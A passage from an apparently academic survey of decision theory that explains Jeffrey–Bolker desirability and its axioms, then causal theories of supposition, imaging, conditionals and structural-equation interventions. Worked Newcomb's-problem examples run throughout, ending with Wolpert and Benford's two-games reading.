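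Jeffrey objected to the acts that Savage's agent has to rank. One of them yields thermonuclear war if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. Herrmann (2023) recounts in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* that Jeffrey argued no agent could take such a gamble seriously without revising her beliefs about what causes wars and weather. Her ranking would then reflect the revised beliefs, but it was supposed to measure her original ones.

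### Propositions and desirability

A proposition corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Not A" is the set of other worlds, and "A or B" is the set of worlds in which at least one is true. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. Bolker's algebra is also complete, which means that it contains the disjunction of any set of its members, even an infinite set. It is atomless too, which means that every proposition except the contradiction splits into two narrower ones, neither of them contradictory. For example, "I one-box and the box is full" splits according to whether it rains tomorrow. No proposition is the most specific, so none can serve as a Savage consequence.

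One probability measure P covers the whole algebra. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B), and its utility is

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Jeffrey called U desirability. It is the utility the agent expects assuming the proposition is true, or roughly how welcome the news of it would be. Suppose she gives swimming without cramp a probability of 0.19 and a utility of 10, and swimming with cramp a probability of 0.01 and a utility of −30. The desirability of swimming is (1.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 8. The −30 is also an average, which could come from a 1% chance of drowning, at −2,010, and a 99% chance of mere pain, at −10.

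### The axioms and Bolker's theorem

As in Savage's theory, the aim is to derive these numbers from preferences, which now rank every proposition except the contradiction. The derivation relies mainly on two axioms.

Averaging applies to propositions A and B that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent among all three. In the example, swimming has a desirability of 8, between 10 and −30.

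Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose a host values a guest's arrival on Monday at 10, on Tuesday at 10, on Wednesday at 40 and on Thursday at −20. She gives Monday and Tuesday a probability of 0.2 each, and Wednesday and Thursday 0.1 each. "Monday or Wednesday" then has a desirability of (2 + 4) / 0.3 = 20, and so does "Tuesday or Wednesday". If Tuesday had a probability of 0.3 instead, the desirability of "Tuesday or Wednesday" would drop to 17.5, because Wednesday would count for less. Her indifference between the two disjunctions therefore shows that she thinks Monday and Tuesday equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition she uses. With Thursday in place of Wednesday, she is again indifferent, because both disjunctions have a desirability of 0.

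Broome finds it unsatisfactory that one has to explain this axiom by appeal to expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to justify. He adds that Savage's P4, which tests for equal probability with bets, has the same defect.

*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) states a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. The theorem applies if an agent's preferences form a complete ranking of a complete atomless algebra and satisfy averaging, impartiality and a technical continuity condition. There are then a probability measure P and a desirability function U such that she prefers A to B exactly when U(A) > U(B). No real person has ranked infinitely many propositions. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could coherently extend the preferences she has.

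Averaging is weaker than the corresponding principles in other theories. Under Savage's axioms, someone who prefers a billion dollars to fine weather must also prefer "war if heads, a billion if tails" to "war if heads, fine weather if tails". Herrmann points out that the same person might still prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars", because each disjunct is weighted by its own probability, which the agent cannot replace with the odds of a coin. Suppose war has a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −10,000, fine weather a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 1, and the billion a probability of one in a million and a utility of 1,000. If no two of them can happen together, "war or fine weather" has a desirability of about −19, while "war or a billion dollars" has one of about −9,989, because if the second disjunction is true, war is almost certainly the reason.

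### Partition invariance

A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. For any partition of this kind, desirability satisfies

U(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S),

where S runs over the members of the partition that are compatible with A. This is EDT's formula, but here it follows from the rule for disjunctions, and its value is the same for every partition. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and argues that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have it.

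Suppose the agent gives each act a probability of 0.5, and R = 0.99.

| Proposition | Column in the first table | Column in the second table | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, and the million is there | full | right | 0.495 | 1,000,000 |
| One-box, and it is not | empty | wrong | 0.005 | 0 |
| Two-box, and the million is there | full | wrong | 0.005 | 1,001,000 |
| Two-box, and it is not | empty | right | 0.495 | 1,000 |

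"I one-box and the box is full" and "I one-box and the prediction is right" are true in the same worlds, so they are the same proposition, with one probability and one utility. Both tables therefore give the same expected utilities under EDT, 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

In Savage's framework, changing the columns changed the answer because each column had a single probability for both acts. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the probability of "full" is 0.99 in the one-boxing row and 0.01 in the two-boxing row. The four-column table that combines the two sets of headings also works, because "full and right" is incompatible with two-boxing and so has probability zero in that row.

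The figures do not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to one-box. If she lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and keeps R the same, the probabilities in the first two rows shrink in proportion, and one-boxing is still worth 990,000.

### Why preferences do not fix the probabilities

Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability measure, but Bolker's usually allows many. The table below describes two agents in Newcomb's problem. The first is the agent above, who cares only about money. Her utilities are in thousands, shifted so that the game is worth zero to her before she knows what she will do. On the old scale it was worth 500.5.

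| | First agent's P | First agent's U | Second agent's P | Second agent's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, full | 0.495 | 499.5 | 0.742 | 333.2 |
| One-box, empty | 0.005 | −500.5 | 0.0025 | −1,001.0 |
| Two-box, full | 0.005 | 500.5 | 0.0075 | 333.7 |
| Two-box, empty | 0.495 | −499.5 | 0.248 | −997.0 |

The second agent's probability for any proposition in the algebra is the first agent's probability multiplied by 1 + U/1,001, where U is the first agent's utility for that proposition. The second agent's utility is U divided by the same factor. Both utilities rank propositions in the same order, so the two agents have exactly the same preferences. Yet the first agent gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it about 0.745. They also disagree about the predictor's accuracy, since the probability of a full box given two-boxing is 0.01 for the first agent and about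 0.03 for the second.

Savage could have told the two agents apart by asking whether they would rather win a prize for one-boxing or the same prize for two-boxing. Jeffrey's agents have no preferences about such bets unless they think the bets might be on offer, so their preferences provide less information for deriving probabilities. But if an agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only the original probability measure is possible, because for any other measure the factor would be negative for some propositions, making their probabilities negative.

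James Joyce's repair is to have the agent rank propositions by how likely she thinks they are, as well as by how much she would like them to be true. Further axioms govern the likelihood ranking and require the two rankings to be consistent with each other. The probabilities are then unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. In the example, the first agent judges the two acts equally likely and the second does not, so we can tell which probabilities and utilities belong to each agent.

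The repair abandons Savage's plan of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, accepts this because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. Newcomb's problem gives his view some support, because the argument for one-boxing depends on R, and the table shows that an agent's complete preferences may not reveal what she thinks R is.

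### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend the framework from a different starting point, an agent who regards herself as part of the natural world. They propose two requirements for any model of how she thinks. Richness requires the model to include every proposition she can entertain, including propositions about her own acts and beliefs. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever she is certain cannot happen. The view is "subjective" because the model must fit the world as she takes it to be.

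Savage's framework gives the agent's own acts no probabilities and makes her rank acts that she knows are unavailable, so it meets neither requirement. In Jeffrey's framework, the four possible results of Newcomb's problem combine by "or" into fifteen propositions, each describing something that might happen. An austere framework can still have infinitely many propositions to rank, since an atomless algebra is infinite.

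In his dissertation, Herrmann judges that the framework is almost rich, but not quite. "I one-box" and "it will rain" are both propositions with probabilities, and nothing in the algebra represents the agent's view that the first is up to her. The theorist has to specify separately which propositions are options.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use the fact that acts are propositions to study agents who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each at first sees only "divide it" or "fight over it". On reflection they split "divide it" into finer acts, which are already in the algebra, and find that one of these gives the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind, as each wanted. London and Mohseni consider probabilities for one's own acts essential here, because an agent who has not yet thought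 an option through is uncertain what form it will take.

### Whether one-boxing follows

Herrmann and colleagues separate two things that people call decision theory. A framework represents beliefs and desires, and a rule of choice picks an act based on that representation. EDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability. People often identify EDT with Jeffrey's framework because it is the rule he first proposed there, but the framework allows other rules.

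In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent above gives "the box is full" an unconditional probability of 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. If a causal decision theorist uses this probability for both acts and takes the utilities from the same table, one-boxing has an expected utility of 500,000 and two-boxing has 501,000.

She has accepted the algebra, the axioms and every probability and utility in the table, and she takes both boxes. One-boxing therefore follows from EDT's rule, not from the framework. But her calculation is no longer partition invariant. If she uses "right" and "wrong" as the states instead, one-boxing comes out ahead, as it did under Savage's formula. To justify using "full" and "empty", she needs a claim about what her act can influence, which Jeffrey's framework can't express because it contains no causal notions. Joyce nevertheless maintains that causal decision theory needs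 Jeffrey's theory as its underlying account of desire to be formulated adequately.

Broome makes a similar distinction between valuation and decision. One of his examples is a government deciding whether to expand the money supply when the public usually foresees what the government will do.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Do not expand | no change | depression |
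| Expand | increased employment | inflation |

Expanding is better in both columns, so by dominance the government should expand. Yet learning that it will hold back would be good news, because the public has probably foreseen that too, and stable prices are better than inflation. Broome takes desirability to measure this second kind of goodness, which he thinks causal decision theory cannot recognise. A two-boxer can agree that it would be better, in this sense, if she were to one-box, and still take both boxes. This reading protects the framework from the objections to EDT, but the framework then no longer advises agents on what to do. Broome accepts that valuation must connect with decision in the end, though not always directly.

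### EDT as a calculus of constraints

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) gives those who do adopt EDT's rule a way to calculate with diagrams. Boxes stand for random processes, and wires carry results from one process to another. The diagrams follow the laws of a partial Markov category, an algebraic structure for random processes that can fail. Failure expresses constraints. A component called a comparator takes two results, passes them on if they are equal, and fails otherwise.

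In their model of Newcomb's problem, a comparator requires the prediction to match the act. To evaluate one-boxing, the theorist adds the constraint that the act is one-boxing, discards the cases that violate a constraint, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and averages the utilities. If the match must be exact, one-boxing has value M and two-boxing has value T, as in EDT when R = 1.

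The diagram makes two assumptions explicit. The first is that the link between act and prediction constrains both together, without requiring the act to influence the prediction. The second is that EDT evaluates an act as it would an observation, by keeping only the cases that agree with it. Causal decision theorists object to evaluating acts this way.

### The smoking lesion

Di Lavore and Román also model the smoking lesion, a standard case against EDT. In this hypothetical case, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless.

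| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −999 | 1 |
| Do not smoke | −1,000 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in either column, and CDT recommends it. Under EDT, the answer depends on how strongly smoking indicates cancer. If the probability of cancer is x given smoking and y given not smoking, smoking is worth 1 − 1,000x and abstaining is worth −1,000y, so EDT recommends abstaining when x − y > 0.001. With x = 0.2 and y = 0.05, for example, smoking is worth −199 and abstaining is worth −50.

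The case is meant to show that EDT treats good news as if it were a good result. The abstainer gives up a pleasure to improve her evidence about a gene she already has or lacks. The case has the same structure as Nozick's disease case. The threshold is 0.001, as in Newcomb's problem, because the sure gain is again a thousandth of the large stake. An evidentialist who wants to one-box and also to smoke must therefore explain why the two correlations differ.

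One explanation uses the assumption, which Di Lavore and Román find implicit in the story, that people who desire to smoke tend to smoke. If the agent already knows how strong her desire is, she may learn nothing more about the gene from her choice, in which case x equals y and EDT recommends smoking too. This reply, known as the tickle defence, depends on how much agents know about themselves. The case doesn't count against the framework, since a causal theorist can use the same propositions and recommend smoking.

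### Acts of probability zero

A more technical problem with the framework itself is that it assigns no defined value to an act the agent is sure she won't perform. If she has firmly decided to two-box, one-boxing has probability zero, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined. Yet EDT would value one-boxing at $990,000 if she thought there was one chance in a billion that she would do it. The act she is sure of has the same desirability as a tautology such as "I two-box or I don't", so she seems to have become indifferent about it.

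Jeffrey's answer was to compare the agent's desirabilities before and after the decision. When she thinks she is equally likely to one-box or two-box, the game is worth $500,500 to her. Once she is certain that she will one-box, it is worth $990,000, so she can say that she is better off for having decided. Joyce accepts this comparison but points out that the agent still cannot compare the acts she has rejected with each other. Someone who chose A because it was better than B, and who thinks that B was better than C, should still be able to say so after deciding.

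Joyce replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with Rényi–Popper measures, which take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. The probability of a full box given one-boxing can then be 0.99 even for an agent who is certain that they will take both boxes. But Bolker's theorem does not cover acts of probability zero. If B has probability zero, then U(A or B) equals U(A), whereas the averaging axiom requires it to lie strictly between U(A) and U(B) whenever the agent prefers one to the other. The axioms therefore exclude every proposition of probability zero except the contradiction. Joyce had to prove a new theorem about preferences under a supposition, which he also uses as a foundation for CDT.

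Bolker defended the exclusion by arguing that an agent can leave out propositions she considers impossible, and Herrmann and colleagues count it in the framework's favour, as part of its austerity. This seems right for coins that decide the weather, but it is much less attractive for acts, because an agent who has made up her mind would have only one option left to evaluate.

A perfect predictor creates the same difficulty for results. If R = 1, "I two-box and the box is full" has probability zero, so it is not in Bolker's algebra and has no utility. The argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more if the box is full needs that proposition to have a utility. A two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor therefore needs some way to suppose what she is certain will not happen.

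## Adding causation to the axioms: theories of supposition and intervention

Suppose a machine replaces the predictor. It waits until the agent has reached for one box or both, then fills the opaque box if she reached for one and empties it if she reached for both, with an error rate of 1%. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, every proposition about her act and the contents has the same probability and utility as in Newcomb's problem with R = 0.99. Yet a causal decision theorist should one-box against the machine and two-box against the predictor, so no formula that uses only those probabilities and utilities can give both answers.

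She could add propositions about machines and predictors to the algebra, as Lewis did with his dependency hypotheses, but Jeffrey's axioms do not identify which propositions describe causal dependence. A foundation for CDT therefore needs a new primitive, a basic notion that the axioms govern but do not define. Philosophers and economists have tried several: probability under a supposition, preference under a hypothesis, and intervention.

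### Conditioning and imaging

To suppose a proposition C is to revise one's probabilities on the assumption that C is true. P(X ‖ C) is the probability of X under the supposition of C. Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* requires that, for each C, the revised probabilities obey the laws of probability and give C a probability of 1. It also requires P(X ‖ C) to be at least P(X and C), so supposing C never lowers the probability of any world where C is true.

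One way to suppose that C is true is to condition on it, which discards the worlds where C is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976, instead moves the probability of each world where C is false to the most similar world where C is true. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes the most similar world to be the one where the agent acts differently but the contents of the box stay the same.

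| World | Original probability | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing | Imaging on two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-box, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-box, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on one-boxing divides 0.495 by 0.5, so the box is full with probability 0.99. Imaging on one-boxing moves 0.005 from "two-box, full" to "one-box, full", and 0.495 from "two-box, empty" to "one-box, empty", which leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5. Imaging on two-boxing leaves it at 0.5 as well. The expected utilities are then

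one-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

Imaging also works with a perfect predictor. If R = 1, only "one-box, full" and "two-box, empty" have positive probability, 0.5 each. Imaging on two-boxing moves the first 0.5 to "two-box, full", a world to which the agent had given probability 0. She can then say what taking both boxes would yield if the million is there, which conditioning does not allow.

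Imaging gives the causal answer only because of how the theorist measured similarity. Suppose instead that the most similar world is the one that preserves whether the prediction was correct. The 0.495 in "two-box, empty" then moves to "one-box, full", so imaging on one-boxing gives a probability of 0.99 that the box is full, the same as conditioning. Causal decision theorists reject this measure because it backtracks, meaning that it reasons from a different act now to a different prediction in the past. They may be right to reject it for making choices, but that is a causal judgment, and the theorist makes it before imaging.

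### Lewis's triviality result

It would be simpler to treat "if I one-box, the box is full" as one more proposition in the algebra, but its probability can stop matching the conditional probability of a full box given one-boxing when the agent learns something new. In the four-world model, that conditional probability starts at 0.99. The proposition has the same probability if it is true in the two worlds where the prediction is right. If the agent then learns that the box is empty, the proposition still has a probability of 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99, but the conditional probability of a full box given one-boxing drops to zero.

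Lewis proved, also in 1976, that choosing different worlds would not help. Write A → B for the conditional, and assume that its probability equals P(B | A) and goes on doing so whatever the agent learns. If she learns B, the conditional must have probability P(B | A and B) = 1. If she learns that B is false, it must have probability P(B | A and not B) = 0. Her present probability for the conditional is the average of these two, weighted by how likely she is to learn each:

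P(A → B) = P(B) × 1 + P(not B) × 0 = P(B).

By assumption, P(A → B) equals P(B | A). So P(B | A) equals P(B), and A is no evidence about B. But in Newcomb's problem P(B | A) is 0.99 and P(B) is 0.5.

Some one-boxers defend their choice by setting the probability of "if I were to two-box, I would get only the thousand" equal to the corresponding conditional probability. The result shows that they cannot make this a general rule for propositions. It does not affect EDT, because EDT's formula uses conditional probabilities, not conditionals. A causal decision theorist who wants conditionals can get their probabilities from imaging. Lewis showed that, on Stalnaker's account of conditionals, the probability of "if A were true, B would be" is the probability B has after imaging on A, which is 0.5 here.

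### Armendt: preference under a hypothesis

The quickest way to give CDT a representation theorem is to use Savage's. Gibbard did this in 1984 by adding the conditions that each state determines everything the agent cares about for each act, and that she is certain the states do not depend on what she does. Savage's expected utility then equals causal expected utility. The result still relies on constant acts, which was Joyce's main reason for seeking a better theorem.

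Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, supplies a theorem for Skyrms's version of CDT, which weights outcomes by the probabilities of factors outside the agent's influence. Ellery Eells had objected that Skyrms's theory lacked such a theorem and that agents could not be expected to know which factors to use. Armendt tries to answer both objections with one new primitive, preference for one thing under the hypothesis that another is true. This differs from preference for the two together. For example, having medical insurance is very attractive under the hypothesis that one is in hospital with a serious illness, but being in hospital with a serious illness is not attractive under the hypothesis that one is insured, even though the conjunction is the same in both cases.

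Armendt's agent ranks propositions, and lotteries over propositions, under every hypothesis. Eleven axioms, which he adapts from Fishburn, govern the ranking. One carries a weaker form of Bolker's averaging axiom over to hypotheses, such as a sunny or a cloudy holiday for someone who plans to swim. The axioms yield a unique probability measure P and a utility function U, unique up to its zero and unit, such that for any partition into states S

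U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A under the hypothesis S).

The weights are unconditional probabilities, as in Savage's formula. For an agent who cares only about money and thinks her act has no effect on the contents, the theory gives these values in dollars.

| | Hypothesis: she one-boxes | No hypothesis | Hypothesis: she two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 990,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Two-boxing | 991,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |

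The 991,000 is the value of taking both boxes on the hypothesis that she will in fact take one, since the million is then probably there. CDT compares the two figures in the middle column. EDT compares 990,000 with 11,000, the value of each act on the hypothesis that she performs it. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in every column, so EDT favours one-boxing only because it takes the two acts' values from different columns.

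The formula gives $501,000 for two-boxing whichever states the agent uses. With "right" and "wrong", the box is equally likely to be full or empty under either hypothesis, so two-boxing is worth $501,000 under both. CDT thus regains the partition invariance that it lost in Jeffrey's framework. Calculating with the ordinary utility of "I two-box and S" still requires choosing the states carefully, and Armendt provides a test. Under the hypothesis S, the act must have the same value whether or not the agent also supposes that she performs it. "Full" passes, because two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 either way. "Right" fails, because two-boxing falls from $501,000 to $1,000 once she also supposes that she two-boxes. The outcomes must also be specific enough to account for all of the act's value. Armendt's test provides a criterion for choosing small worlds, which Savage could not offer, and it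 is stated wholly in terms of the agent's preferences.

Joyce doubts that the test has anything to do with causation, and Armendt concedes that states may pass it for reasons unrelated to causation. I think the table suggests where causation comes in.

Causation enters with the figure of 991,000, which is the value of two-boxing on the hypothesis that the agent one-boxes. To calculate it, she has to keep the probable contents of the box fixed while changing the act. For an evidentialist who evaluates only conjunctions, "I two-box and I one-box" is a contradiction and has no value.

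Joyce's other objection is to the axiom that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, the agent would rank something higher under the first than under the second, and something else higher under the second than under the first. If the first hypothesis is that an asteroid will destroy all life in five minutes, and the second is that a thousand years of peace lie ahead, it is hard to think of anything that would be better under the first.

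### Joyce: one theorem for both theories

Joyce starts from two rankings. The agent compares how likely X is under the supposition of C with how likely Y is under the supposition of D, and she compares how much she would like them in the same way. Of the seven axioms, three carry most of the philosophical weight:

- Supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing.
- Under any one supposition, her beliefs and desires obey the same laws as when she supposes nothing. For Joyce, these are Bolker's axioms together with laws for comparing likelihoods.
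- A fully specified outcome is equally good under every supposition, so supposing alters her beliefs but not her basic desires.

If her rankings satisfy all seven, exactly one supposition function P(X ‖ C) represents her beliefs, and a utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, represents her desires.

The proof begins by applying an extended version of Bolker's theorem under each supposition separately. This gives each supposition its own utility scale, with unrelated zeros and units. Two shared points are enough to convert one scale to another, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Joyce finds two such points for any two suppositions whose ranges of value overlap, and an axiom ensures that a chain of overlaps connects all the suppositions.

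The theorem doesn't require supposition to be causal. It yields EDT if we add an axiom that makes supposition evidential, and CDT if we add axioms that make it track causal beliefs. On Joyce's view, the two theories agree about what value is but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess her acts.

The four worlds show how much the theorem leaves open. Joyce's three requirements on supposition allow the probability of a full box to be from 0.495 to 0.995 supposing one-boxing, and from 0.005 to 0.505 supposing two-boxing. One-boxing could therefore be worth up to $989,000 more than two-boxing, or up to $11,000 less. Evidentialists could once argue that their theory had a satisfactory foundation and CDT did not. Joyce's theorem removes that argument without providing a new one for CDT.

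### Bradley: preferences over conditionals

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) adds conditionals to the things an agent ranks. The agent can rank "if it rains, the trip is off" as well as "it will rain". A Savage act becomes a conjunction of conditionals, one for each state. Bradley places axioms on a single preference ranking and derives from them Jeffrey's formula for ordinary propositions and Savage's formula for these conjunctions.

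In Newcomb's problem, the agent then values "I two-box" at $11,000. She values "if the box is full I get $1,001,000, and if it is empty I get $1,000" at 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Bradley concludes that Savage and Jeffrey were describing different prospects and do not conflict. That seems right about valuation, but an agent about to take both boxes still has to decide which of the two prospects she is choosing, and the theorem does not settle that.

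Bradley also derives Adams's Thesis, which equates the degree of belief in a conditional with the conditional probability. Lewis's result seems to rule this out. His proof splits the conditional into the case where B is true and the case where it is false. Bradley's theory gives the agent degrees of belief in ordinary propositions and simple conditionals, but not in compounds such as "the box is empty, and if I one-box it is full", so the split is unavailable. Bradley thinks people's use of conditionals supports Adams's Thesis strongly enough to justify giving up the assumption that conditionals obey Boolean logic.

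The theorem has a drawback similar to Armendt's. It requires that, for any two prospects, some further fact could make the first exactly as good as the second, and Bradley admits that this condition is far from weak. Its conditionals are also indicative. Someone may be 99% confident that if she one-boxes the box is full, and still deny that one-boxing would make any difference to whether it is full. CDT needs judgments about what difference an act would make, which Bradley's conditionals don't express.

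### Structural equations and interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a different primitive popular. A structural equation model divides variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Newcomb's problem needs two exogenous variables. Let D be 1 if the agent is disposed to one-box and 0 if she is disposed to two-box, with probability 0.5 each. Let E be 1 if the predictor makes an error, which has probability 0.01 whatever D is. The equations are

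act: A = D

box: F = D if E = 0, and F = 1 − D if E = 1

payoff: Y = M × F + T × (1 − A),

where A = 1 means one-boxing and F = 1 means a full box. The four combinations of D and E produce the four worlds, with the same probabilities as before.

An intervention, written do(A = 1), replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and keeps the other equations unchanged. Observing A = 1 reveals that D = 1, so the box is full with probability 0.99. Setting A = 1 leaves the probability that D = 1 at 0.5, so the box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The expected payoff is $500,000 under do(A = 1) and $501,000 under do(A = 0).

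These figures match those from imaging because structural equation models without causal loops correspond to a class of models that use the most similar world, as Joseph Halpern proved in 2013. The equations make explicit what imaging left to the measure of similarity. Replacing D with A in the equation for the box describes the machine that responds to the agent's reach. The box is then full with probability 0.99 under do(A = 1) and 0.01 under do(A = 0), so one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

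### Deriving the causal model from preferences

Halpern and Piermont (2024) show in *Subjective Causality* how to recover an agent's equations from her preferences over interventions. Suppose a central banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate at 5% and setting it at 5% while also fixing unemployment at 6%. If she cares about unemployment, she must think that a rate of 5% would bring it to 6% anyway. Her actions may also be conditional, such as "if inflation is high, raise the rate; otherwise do nothing".

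Their axioms are as follows.

- Cancellation requires, among other things, that an action at least as good as another in every situation be at least as good overall.
- Model uniqueness excludes uncertainty about the equations.
- Definiteness requires every variable to take some value after an intervention.
- Centeredness requires that setting variables to the values they already have change nothing.
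- Recursivity excludes causal loops.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some causal model, probability measure over the exogenous variables and utility function represent them. The model is unique if the agent's preferences always single out one value for each variable after an intervention. If she is indifferent between two outcomes, we cannot tell from her preferences which one she expects.

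The result applies only when each variable can take finitely many values. It also requires an agent who is unsure whether she faces a predictor or a machine to treat that question as another exogenous variable. And it covers a single decision, not a series of interventions in which later ones depend on earlier ones. Halpern and Piermont expect causal models and similarity models to differ for such a series, because the order of two interventions can matter in a similarity model.

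In Newcomb's problem, the theorem implies that if an agent who cares only about money satisfies the axioms and prefers do(A = 1) to do(A = 0), any model that represents her must have her act influence the contents of the box in some situation. Otherwise two-boxing would pay $1,000 more in every situation. A theorist who counts ordinary one-boxing as a preference for do(A = 1) must therefore say that every one-boxer either believes in something like the machine or violates the axioms. Most one-boxers would deny that belief, and evidentialists would say that the theorist has misdescribed their choice.

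Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, separates interventions from bets. The decision maker first chooses which variables to set, and then bets on the rest. One variable causes another if setting the first to a different value, with all other variables held fixed, changes her bets on the second. In Schenone's example, an econometrician, Alex, bets on the earnings of a citizen, Mr Kane. Alex may bet differently after observing that Kane earned a degree than after forcing him to get one, because a degree Kane chose to earn is also evidence of his ability.

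Three axioms link causes to beliefs. The first rules out causal loops. The second requires that the causes of a variable always carry some information about it that nothing else replaces. The third requires that if neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the decision maker knows the causes of both. Schenone proves that, given some background assumptions, these axioms hold exactly when a single graph of arrows represents both her causal judgments and the patterns of dependence in her beliefs. Under a fourth axiom, once she knows all the causes of a variable, it makes no difference whether she observed them or set them. This axiom lets her calculate the effects of interventions from ordinary probabilities, as Pearl does.

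Two background assumptions restrict how Newcomb's problem can be modelled. First, the decision maker must include every common cause among her variables. If she lists only the act and the contents, they are correlated although neither causes the other, which violates the third axiom. Adding the agent's disposition removes the violation. Second, every combination of values must have positive probability. This rules out a perfect predictor and an agent who never acts against her disposition, so the equation A = D would need a small random term.

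Schenone's bets, unlike the 99-cent conditional bet on the million, cover the case where someone has forced the agent to one-box. One-boxers and two-boxers should then both pay only 50 cents for a dollar bet on the million, since a forced choice is no evidence about the prediction. The two camps can therefore share a causal model and agree on every bet about it. They disagree about whether an agent deciding freely should treat her own choice the way Alex treats a degree he has forced on Kane or the way he treats a degree Kane chose to earn. Alex never has to settle this because he and Kane are different people, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has both roles.

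Each way of treating the choice has a drawback. If the agent treats it as evidence, she gives up $1,000 that she believes she could take without affecting anything else. If she treats it as an intervention, the prediction has only a 50% chance in her model of matching the act she sets, although the predictor in the story is right 99% of the time. A causal decision theorist can reply that the 50% applies to a comparison of hypothetical acts, and that once the agent has chosen, she will still expect the predictor to have been right.

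## Denying that a revision is needed: Newcomb's problem as incompletely specified

Another response to Newcomb's problem is that decision theory needs no revision because the story leaves out information that any theory would need. Two readers who fill in the missing information differently will make different choices, even if they accept the same decision theory.

### What the predictor's record leaves open

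Levi's warning about what a predictor's record measures points to a gap of this kind. Suppose that 99% of people two-box and the predictor always predicts two-boxing. He is right 99% of the time, but wrong about every one-boxer. One-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. Suppose instead that, out of every 100 people, he correctly predicts the single one-boxer and 98 of the 99 two-boxers. He is still right 99% of the time, but EDT now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at about $11,100.

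Stalnaker first imagined a predictor of the first kind. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes him recalling that two-boxing seemed so obvious to him that he thought a predictor could be about 90% accurate by expecting it of everyone. He added that he was wrong about how people choose.

Stating the accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers, as the definition of R does, easily closes this gap. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the average of the two rates exceeds the usual threshold, even if the rates differ. Neal wonders whether evidentialists would follow their theory if the predictor were right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, but the one-boxer must leave $1,000 behind while being 80% confident that the other box is empty. Using a single R for both groups removes this oddity, and EDT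 and CDT still disagree.

### Two games in one story

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that Newcomb's problem does not specify which probabilities the agent controls. Benford, a physicist who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box, asking "why fight a God-like being?"

Their argument starts from the joint distribution of choice and prediction, which gives the probability of each of the four combinations. There are two ways to factor it:

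P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice and prediction) = P(choice | prediction) × P(prediction).

Wolpert and Benford turn each line into a game in which the predictor sets one factor and the agent sets the other. They call the reasoner who has the first game in mind Fearful. In Fearful's game, the predictor sets how the prediction depends on the choice, and the agent sets only the probability x that she one-boxes. Her expected payoff is

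x × RM + (1 − x) × [(1 − R)M + T].

With a perfect predictor this is xM + (1 − x)T, so she should set x at 1 and one-box.

The second reasoner, Realist, thinks the predictor sets only the probability q of predicting one-boxing, while the agent sets the probability of her choice given the prediction. Since she can't see the prediction, she must use the same probability x of one-boxing for both predictions. Her expected payoff is then qM + (1 − x)T, so she should set x at 0 and two-box. Each game has a definite answer, and on this view maximising expected utility never conflicts with dominance once we know which game the agent is playing.

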